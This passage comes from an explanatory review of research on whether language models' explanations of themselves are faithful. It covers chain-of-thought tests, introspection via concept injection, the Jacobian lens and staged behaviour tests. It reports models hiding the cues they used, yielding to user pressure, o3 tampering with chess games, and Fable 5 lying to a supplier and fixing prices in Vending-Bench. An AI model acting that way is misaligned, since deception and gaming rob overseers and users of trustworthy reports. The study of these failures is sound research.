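Testers can check the first two by editing the text. In early experiments on Claude models, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. Young notes that the effect varied greatly from task to task. Sometimes a model makes a mistake in its chain of thought without any editing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to add up the perimeter. Following the written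 steps would give a different answer, so the correct value must have come from computation that the text doesn't show.

A chain of thought can also carry a cue's influence without naming it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured this by mixing questions and reasoning from different runs. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the cued answer after reading that question and that reasoning. Then

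direct effect = p(cued question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written under the cue) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving the cued answer when it reads the original question and its original reasoning. Adding the cue but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Leaving the cue out but using the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present raises it from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. In this example, most of the cue's influence passes through the reasoning.

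In three small models on three sets of questions, Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's note had a clear indirect effect, meaning it influenced the answer through the chain of thought, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. When the cue revealed the answer in metadata, the direct effect, which bypasses the chain of thought, was generally larger. They conclude that a model may use its chain of thought to reach its answer even when that chain of thought omits the cue.

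That is a fair objection to the view that the text has no effect on the model's answer. But an argument written to justify the professor's answer would also push the model towards that answer, just as people in the choice-blindness experiments came to hold attitudes they had been tricked into defending. Someone reading the argument still wouldn't learn from it that a professor's note could change the model's answer.

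### Choice blindness in models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiments with swapped photographs to 15 models. Each model read two possible replies to a user, chose the better one and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had chosen the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

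DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false claims in a pilot, but its reply in one case resembled the human results. It had preferred reply B because B at least tried to steer the conversation towards a solution, and had called reply A unhelpful and repetitive. When told it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and said B introduced a confusing tangent.

Wu also gave 50 people a version of the task, and they missed 91% of the swaps. But the models had a large advantage because their first answer was still in the conversation, while the people saw only the swapped reply and had to remember what they had chosen.

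To make the false claims harder to detect, Wu had the models state their first choice as a label, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still caught nearly every false claim.

A model that accepts a false claim while its own choice is still visible may be going along with the user. In another condition, the user described the choice correctly, said the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% among the 13 models Wu could compare. Wu treats giving in to this pressure as a separate failure, because many of these models had corrected the false claim when it was stated calmly. But in any single trial it is hard to tell whether a model is going along with the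 user or has failed to notice the swap, so the experiment is better evidence that models will defend a choice they didn't make than that they miss the swap.

Models treat an answer differently when the text presents it as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer it can see. This tendency disappeared when researchers said the answer came from another model. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

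### Asking what would change the answer

A counterfactual test compares what a model did with what it does when one detail is changed. The tester can have the model generate the change. For example, if the refund model predicts that it would have refused the kettle claim had the receipt been more than 60 days old, the tester can resubmit the claim with a receipt that old.

Models have done poorly at proposing changes to an input that would change their own answer. When researchers asked several models for such edits, the edits usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models typically changed too little and their answers stayed the same. A user learns almost nothing from a large edit, since anyone could guess that changing every detail might change the answer.

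This doesn't show that the models' stated reasons are false. A model may be right that the age of a receipt matters but wrong about the cutoff it uses. But a customer deciding whether to send in a claim needs to know the cutoff, and the model's answer could mislead her.

Another kind of test changes only the wording and keeps the facts the same. In one experiment, four leading models worked on a task that was impossible by design, and described how unpleasant it was each time they used a tool. In some runs, the models had a tool that was described as clearing their internal buffers and restoring their balance. In others, they had a tool with a neutral description. Neither tool helped, but all four models reported significantly less unpleasantness with the soothing description, even when told to ignore the wording.

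A person who takes a sugar pill may sincerely report feeling better even though the illness has not changed. The tool's description may likewise have altered some internal state in the models. Either way, their reports depended on what the description led one to expect, so they are poor evidence of how the task was going. The anxiety scores from the Luxembourg interviews have the same weakness, because they depended on the interviewer's style.

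### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

The evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from asking whether they help somebody predict the model. If the refund model explains that it paid because the customer had a receipt, an observer should expect it to refuse similar claims without one. Mayne and colleagues turned this into a measure. A second model, the predictor, sees the first model's answer to one case and guesses its answer to a slightly different case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

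gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a model judges that a man in his forties does not have heart disease, and gives his age as the main reason. The next patient is identical except that he is in his sixties. A predictor that has only the first answer may predict the same answer for him, while one that also has the explanation may predict a different one. Asking the model about the second patient shows which prediction was right. If predictors are right in 80% of cases without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the errors made without explanations.

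Mayne and colleagues took 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair usually differed in one or two features. Because both came from real data, the test avoided the odd combinations of features that automatic editing can produce. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

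A perfect score was impossible because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same case. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every case would have achieved a gain of 77.8%. The gain from the explanations was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

To check whether the predictor had simply benefited from reading any sensible argument, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They tested three models from each family, and the models' own explanations helped the predictor more in every family.

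| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage held even when the other model was stronger. It also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't write a chain of thought first, so it can't come only from models rereading their own reasoning. This counts against the claim in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) that a self-explanation cannot reflect how the answer came about. Sarkar argues that a model writes its explanation by predicting more text and has no record of the earlier computation to consult. That may be true, but the same network writes both texts, so whatever inclined it towards the answer can also influence the explanation.

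The table also supports Nisbett and Wilson. Explanations by other models provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so an outsider could have supplied most of what was useful in the models' own explanations. The remaining gain is small but consistent, and may come from introspection or from what the models learned about themselves in training.

The average also includes some highly misleading explanations, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. These made up between 5% and 15% of explanations, with the highest rates in the smallest models and mostly 6% to 9% in the leading ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

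Explanations helped most on diabetes, with an average gain of 42.8%, and least on the moral dilemmas, with 6.0%. This suggests that the moral reasons a model gives may be of limited help in judging its friendliness. The tests gave the models no obvious motive to mislead, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that had one.

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still leave out information needed to account for a model's output. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) tested for this by having models generate alternative inputs that fitted their own explanations. The explanations generally did not contain enough information, and those from larger or more accurate models were only slightly better. This is compatible with the 36.5% gain, which leaves most of the predictors' errors in place.

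### Training better explanations

Developers may be able to train models to explain themselves more accurately. But it is hard to know which explanation is right, and graders who reward whatever sounds plausible would train the model to confabulate. To address this, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) planted preference weights in models, so they knew how much each consideration should count in a model's choices and could compare that with its report. Mayne and colleagues cite this work, along with OpenAI's use of "confessions" to train models for honesty, as evidence that training can make models better at putting internal information into words.

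Planted cues also provide a known cause, but a model trained on them may learn a narrow habit. Zaman and Srivastava raise this doubt about a method that trains models to admit when they exploit a flaw in their reward, because its tests closely resembled its training data. A model could even reach a 100% disclosure rate by mentioning every cue, including those it ignored, so the tester must check whether the model mentions a cue more often when removing it would change the answer.

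In a 2026 project, an AI agent searched a model's replies to real user prompts for surprising behaviour, then edited the prompts until it found what caused it. In one case, a model kept misreading a short piece of code. When the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error almost disappeared.

The researchers used thousands of such findings to train models in two ways. Some models learned to predict whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They improved in every setting tested, including planted cues, which the training had not targeted. Others learned to explain their behaviour in their own words, and they improved unevenly. With planted cues, only the larger of the two models improved notably. This is a limitation because a user who asks "Why did you do that?" usually has no particular edit in mind and needs an explanation.

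Even the first result may not involve introspection. A Llama model trained on the same data about a Qwen model's behaviour predicted the Qwen model as well as the Qwen model predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for a model's own explanations, but they studied explanations of particular answers, from models with no special training. So far, training seems to teach facts about how a model behaves, which another model can learn equally well. These facts can still help users who want to know what the model will do.

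### Why a cue goes unmentioned

An explanation that omits a cue may just be brief. Someone asked why they took an umbrella mentions the rain but not that the umbrella was by the door. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by sampling many explanations for the same question and estimating the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the cue. When the cue was the professor's note, the chance reached almost 90% at 16 samples for one small model. They take this rise as a sign that explanations often omit the professor for lack of space. The chance hardly rose for metadata and visual marks.

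The rise could also be a matter of arithmetic. If each explanation independently mentions the cue with probability q, the chance that at least one of k does so is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each explanation mentions the cue with probability q, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentions it is 89% when q is 13%. When q is close to zero, the chance barely rises as samples are added. Neither pattern shows why a single explanation omits the cue. Anthropic found that the less open chains of thought were longer, which is evidence against lack of space being the full explanation. A more direct test is to ask the model to list everything that influenced it, however slightly. If it then names the cue only where the cue mattered, it probably left the cue out of the first explanation for brevity.

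If the model confabulates, asking for more detail will produce more plausible reasons, and the cue will appear only if it looks like a sensible reason. This fits the contrast between the professor's note and the visual marks, because an expert's opinion is a respectable reason for an answer and a row of black squares is not. But concealment could also explain the contrast, since copying an answer from metadata or squares may look worse to admit. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could compare an odd but innocent cue, such as the position of an option, with a plausible but forbidden one, such as a leaked answer from an expert. The model should omit the innocent cue more often if it confabulates, and the forbidden cue more often if it conceals its reasons.

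Sometimes a model gives a false reason when it has no true one to hide. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Its later answers were spread across all ten because it had never chosen one, and its explanation supported whichever option it had named. When the researchers wrote a secret choice and a reason into the conversation beforehand, the model could recover both. Without that text, a false account of the choice can't be a lie, because the model had no earlier choice to lie about.

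A model can conceal its true reason only if that reason is available to it, and its chain of thought sometimes shows that it was. In Young's experiment, measured by keyword counts, models acknowledged the cue about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but 28.6% of the time in their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A model that acknowledged the cue only in its reasoning was probably not confabulating, but it may have left the cue out of its answer simply because final answers are usually shorter.

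Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model might leave out helpful hints to get credit for its answers, or it might comment only on things that look wrong.

Testers could look for concealment by changing whether the model has a reason to hide that it used a cue. They could keep the cue and the requested length of explanation the same, but tell the model in some runs that using the cue is allowed and in others that it will lose marks for using it. If the model follows the cue equally often in both but mentions it only when using it is allowed, it is adapting its explanation to the penalty. If it never mentions the cue, the conversation can't show whether it had access to the true reason when it gave another one.

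## Comparing stated reasons with internal activity

Researchers with access to a network's activations can trace how it reached an answer and compare that with the model's explanation. They can also put a known state into the network and ask the model about it, so they know the right answer before the model replies.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. A network's own units are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated jobs. The team therefore trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped which features drove which others on the way to the answer, and found two calculations running side by side:

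- A rough calculation estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- An exact calculation handled only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5, as if the network had looked the pair up in a memorised table.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. When the team asked Claude how it got this answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The team traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features active as before.

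This is a clear case of confabulation because the researchers learned the actual method from the network rather than from the model's account, and the model had no apparent reason to hide it. The explanation is partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9, but the tracing showed no carrying and no separate addition of the tens. Claude described the method that children learn at school, which is also what an outsider would have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through gradual adjustment of its parameters. Its explanations therefore need not match its method. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes another unusual method, in which Llama 3.1 8B adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers.

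The tracing could have missed something. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the network does. But they also tested the last-digit feature in another task where it is active, working out a journal's publication year from its volume number. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. The evidence for the method is therefore good, though one sum can't show how often models misdescribe their methods.

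### Injecting a concept

In the arithmetic case, researchers had to discover the true cause. Concept injection lets them choose it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in October 2025, tested several Claude models this way:

1. Find the direction for a concept, such as oceans, by comparing the activations just before the model replies to a request about it with the average for requests about other words.
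2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Meanwhile, add the direction to the activations at one of the network's layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have another model grade the replies. To count as a success, a reply must be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and report the injection before it mentions the word.

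The order matters in the last step because the injection itself makes the word more likely to appear. A model that blurts out "oceans" could notice the odd word in its own text and work out that something had happened. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it meets four criteria:

- It is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
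- The influence runs inside the network and not through text the model has already written.
- The model has registered that it is in the state before describing it. An urge to say "love" that comes out as "I am thinking about love" doesn't qualify.

He acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last criterion. That evidence comes from asking the model whether anything unusual is present, which it can't answer from an urge to say a particular word alone.

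Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models claimed a detection in 100 control trials, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Failure was the most common outcome. After an injection of "ocean", one reply denied any injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the replies, which became confused or garbled.

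Describing the experiment in the prompt also helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Even the successful replies contain details that nobody can check, such as a claim that the thought felt like a light turning on in a dark room. A single reply can therefore include both a grounded report and a confabulated description of the experience.

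Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model for its reasons. He wrote the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the direction for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intended. Its claim about its own intention evidently depended on those activations and not only on the visible text. But the model had never chosen the word, so the experiment also shows how to make a model claim an intention it did not form.

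### Whether injection merely produces "yes"

Injecting a concept disturbs the network, which might make it answer "yes" more often to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post on 14 open-weight models, criticises that control. Before choosing a word, a network gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. If d is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and no other answer is possible, then

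P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose that an injection raises d by 3. On a question about whether the Earth is flat, d might go from −10 to −7, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.09%, too small a change for a tester to notice. On the question about injected thoughts, d might go from −1 to 2, raising the probability from 27% to 88%. Judged by probability, the same disturbance would look like a detection only on the second question. Comparing the changes in d is better because they are equal in both cases.

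Across the 14 models, the change for the detection question minus the change for factual questions averaged 0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16). Results for individual models varied widely, from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a bigger one. The post's author suggests that injection mostly makes models less certain, which moves a confident "no" towards "yes" and a confident "yes" towards "no". Tests with reversed questions supported this explanation in some models but not others. None of the 14 was a Claude model, so these results don't show whether Opus 4.1 has the same weakness.

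*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of the problem in Llama 3.1 8B. After correcting for the model's usual preference for "no", the researchers found that the model seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer 97.3% of the time. But the same injections raised d by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for questions such as whether people can breathe underwater. Across all layers and strengths, the changes in d for the two kinds of question were almost perfectly correlated.

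They then designed a task in which a bias towards "yes" would not help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. The same small model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities were strongest for injections in the first few layers and fell to chance for later ones. The yes-or-no result in this model was therefore an artefact, but the network did carry usable information about where its activations had been disturbed.

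Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found further evidence against a simple bias in Gemma 3 27B, one of the open-weight models studied in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They injected the difference between the concepts in a pair, then the same difference with its sign reversed. If detection came from a single direction that promotes "yes", reversing the sign would promote "no", so the model could detect at most one of the two injections. Among pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, it detected both injections in 23.3% of cases. A bias may still contribute to Gemma's detection rate, but it can't account for all of it.

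### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

Even when a model really does detect something, it may not be able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. The ranges below run from the worst layer to the best and exclude incoherent replies.

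| Model | Claims a detection | Names the right concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When the models named a wrong concept, the most common answer was "apple", at 74.8% for Qwen and 21.3% for Llama. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whichever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly detected the injected concept, they should have made related mistakes, such as "sea" for "oceans".

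Three further experiments separated detection from naming. In one, Lederman and Mahowald wrote the concept word into the model's earlier reply, which raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. In another, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the later layers. In the third, wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while right ones came after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer. This suggests that Qwen often named the right concept only because the continuing injection pushed it towards the word.

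Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. On their reading, a model detects that something is unusual and then makes up what it was. The comparison fits wrong guesses such as "apple". A correct guess is harder to classify, because the injection can cause the model to output the injected word without any knowledge of its own state.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, present evidence that some information about the content does survive. They asked a model which of nine concepts they had injected earlier in the conversation. Its responses carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information across the 24 conditions, compared with log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, for perfect answers. A signal that something is unusual can't by itself help the model choose among nine concepts. But Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces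 of an injection may persist in the network and affect later words without the model recognising them as its own earlier state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a content-free signal together with such traces could produce their results.

An independent researcher failed to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B. In 400 trials with an injected concept, no reply met the standard for success, and there were no false alarms in 80 control trials. At low strengths the model didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. This seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald, who got detections and some correct names from the same model. However, the failed attempt used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the model. It also injected the concepts between layers 70 and 100, whereas Lederman and Mahowald found the most detections at layer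 30 and the fewest at layer 70. The failure is therefore weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability, but it shows how narrow the range of working conditions can be.

### The role of post-training

Macar and colleagues looked for the stage of training when detection appears. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. They also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published copies from each stage. After a first round of post-training, in which the model imitates good answers, it could not tell trials with an injected thought from trials without one. It could after the next round, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers to the same request.

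The team then varied this training step and measured the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Training on the pairs gave a difference of +14.4 percentage points, while training only on the better answer from each pair gave −13.5. Swapping the labels, so that the model learned to prefer the worse answers, gave −21.8. The subject of the training examples hardly mattered. The model apparently learned something general from the contrast between answers, even though none of the examples needed to be about introspection.

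Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma through two groups of features. Features in the first group each respond weakly to a particular kind of disturbance. Together they suppress the second group, called gates, which normally promote the answer "no". When the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Gemma therefore answers "no" by default, unless a disturbance overcomes that tendency.

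Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse harmful requests raised its detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues think that in learning to refuse, models also learn to deny having thoughts. If half the trials contain an injection, a "no" from the ordinary model lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 47%, while a "no" from the altered model lowers it to about 28%. A standard assistant's statement that it notices nothing in itself is therefore very weak evidence, because post-training makes that answer likely whether or not there is something to notice.

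### Self-monitoring and introspection

Some philosophers would not call any of this introspection. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues against a "lightweight" definition, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She thinks this is far too broad, because many systems that plainly don't introspect regulate themselves by monitoring their internal states. She also argues that introspection requires a subject that persists while it examines its thoughts, and that language models only appear to have one. Her final objection is that a person who introspects can't be wrong about whose state it is, whereas a model bases its reports on public text that could equally support a judgement about another system.

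The objection about text doesn't fit concept injection well, because a second model that read the same transcript up to the question couldn't tell that a concept had been injected. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues make this kind of advantage part of their definition of introspection. The process must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. This excludes a model that infers its state from its own replies, as any reader could. In their experiments, models reasoning about their own temperature setting met the lightweight definition but failed this one.

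Lederman and Mahowald's controls nevertheless support Zakharova's worry about misidentification. At many layers, an injected model was about as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the layers where Qwen reported thoughts in itself more often than in another model, it still claimed on 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and on 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. An injected model may detect that something is wrong without locating the problem in itself.

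A reliable self-monitor would help people understand why a model acted as it did, whether or not it counted as introspection. A refund model wouldn't need a persistent self to report how a receipt number influenced its last decision. The lack of a persistent self matters more for claims such as "I have always cared about customers", which are about the model's history and lasting character. Detecting a disturbance during a single reply doesn't support such claims.

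### Translating activations into words

Instead of asking the model, researchers can try to read its activations directly. In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for this, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use to find what a model is ready to put into words:

1. Work out how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, both at the current word and at every later one.
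2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for that layer.
3. Multiply new activations h by J, and score every word in the vocabulary as the network's final step would.

Up to some rescaling, the scores are W·J·h, where W is the table that the network uses to turn its last activations into words. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from what the model is about to say in a particular text. For instance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply.

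Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations form a small set that a model can report on, hold in mind when told to, and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside the set. When they suppressed the set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare the set to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic also invited outside commentaries, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two originators of the brain theory. The commentators' questions led to some changes in the work before publication, though this exchange was not a replication.

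The lens only ranks words by a fixed formula, so it can't produce a fluent, made-up story. A researcher could still read too much into a list of suggestive words, so Gurnee and colleagues test whether the representations behind those words affect the model's behaviour. They swap the parts of an activation that correspond to two words, leave the rest alone, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. They also remove the parts for particular words. In one test, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even without being interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so they had partly caused it.

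Another check uses models that researchers trained to have a known fault. For a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". For one trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". These cases show that the method can find a hidden tendency, but not how much it misses. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary item, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network.

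Other methods train a separate system to do the translation. Hahami and colleagues mention two of them. Activation Oracles are language models that learn to answer questions about activations supplied to them, and Predictive Concept Decoders reduce activations to a few concepts and use these to predict behaviour. An oracle can answer in whole sentences, so it is easier to use than a word list, but it can also confabulate by giving the answer that is usually right for texts of that kind, regardless of the activations.

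A tester can look for this by giving the same questions to a model that sees only the text. If that model does as well as the oracle, the activations have added nothing. The tester can also inject a concept that the text doesn't suggest and check whether the oracle's answer changes to match. A decoder's predictions are easier to test because the tester can compare them with what the model later does. Agreement between the translation and the model's explanation is weaker evidence, since both may repeat the same plausible story.

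### Whether models confabulate in general

Opus 4.1 and the large open-weight models rarely or never report injected thoughts on control trials, which is evidence against a general tendency to confabulate. But the same open-weight models make up answers such as "apple" when they have to name what they detected. The accuracy of a self-report therefore depends heavily on the question. Models do worst when the true answer is hard for them to put into words and a conventional answer is available, as with the school method for adding. This also fits the planted-cue experiments, where models mentioned some kinds of cue far more often than others.

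Gurnee and colleagues' work offers a possible explanation. If models can report only on a small part of their processing, they should describe the considerations in that part fairly well and fill in the rest from general knowledge. The rough estimate and the last-digit table would then belong to the part that Claude can't report. This guess is reasonable but untested. Similarly, people in Morris and colleagues' experiments knew more about which factors they had weighed than about how they had combined them.

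Post-training complicates this explanation because a model may detect a state and still deny it. Macar and colleagues report that in an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in such models might work. How well a model appears to detect its own states can evidently depend heavily on what the tester has told it.

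Nearly all of this evidence concerns artificial disturbances, typically single nouns, and none of the injection experiments asked a model about its motives. For the refund model, a tester would need to know whether the customer's entitlement, the receipt number or the presence of a log affected the decision, and whether the model can report each of them. The Jacobian lens might show "fair" before the model pays. If removing that representation didn't change the payment but removing "receipt" stopped it, the model's remark about fairness would be a confabulation, even though fairness had been active in the network.

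## Behaviour in staged situations

A model can call itself honest without giving anything up, but acting honestly may mean finishing a task later than it could by lying. Because questionnaire answers predict conduct badly, many researchers now put the model in an invented situation instead, with a goal, some tools and a harmful shortcut, and record what it does. To test the refund model this way, researchers would run it in a simulated shop with a payout target and a stack of valid claims.

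*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things such a test can measure: a model's ability to do something, for instance when told to (capability), and its tendency to do it without being told (propensity). A model that can write a blackmail letter on request may never write one otherwise, so only propensity bears on whether it is friendly.

### Games and dilemmas

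Economic games are the simplest staged situations. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum such as $10 and the other has to accept. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the division, and then both get nothing. A player who offers $4 in both games is probably generous. One who offers $4 in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game made the first offer to avoid rejection. Comparing the two offers shows how much of a player's generosity depends on the other player's power to reject the division.

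These games have two drawbacks when used with language models. Textbooks discuss them at length, so a model can reproduce the generous answer from memory, and the money is of no use to it.

Games between copies of the same model raise another problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Even a wholly selfish player might cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because the copy will presumably make the same choice.

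Anthropic tests for this style of reasoning with puzzles like Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a sealed box, or both it and an open box that holds $1,000. A near-perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in the sealed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the same network with different safeguards), Anthropic reports that recent Claude models, including Mythos 5, increasingly favour the kind of answer that leaves the $1,000. It notes that such models may find it easier to cooperate with each other, even without communicating. Copies of a model may therefore cooperate because of how they reason, which makes their cooperation weak evidence of kindness.

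Moral dilemmas have a different weakness. The model says which of two harms it would choose, but it loses nothing either way. Dilemmas can still expose an inconsistent principle, as the swerving-car dilemma did with GPT-5.2.

In some early experiments, researchers set models to play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and some models tampered with the game instead of playing it. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games and DeepSeek-R1 in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 tampered with games, but they object that the researchers also counted some unexpected moves as hacking, when these may simply have been bad moves.

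In Vending-Bench Arena, a game run by the outside tester Andon Labs, models manage competing vending machines for a simulated year. They are told to outearn their rivals and that only the most profitable models will go on operating. Anthropic reports that in 2026, Fable 5 falsely told a supplier it had a cheaper offer, and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. Against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start fixing prices. It sent the other models about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, but even after adjusting for that, its rate of collusion was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

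Ruthless play is hard to interpret when the rules call for it and the customers aren't real. Bankrupting friends at Monopoly doesn't make someone a sociopath. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then did it anyway, describing it as market stabilisation. It also noted that it could reasonably skip paying a customer because the customers were simulated. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure, so it evidently didn't treat the simulation as an excuse for everything. Its behaviour in the game can't show what it would refuse to do to real customers.

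### Temptation in simulated jobs

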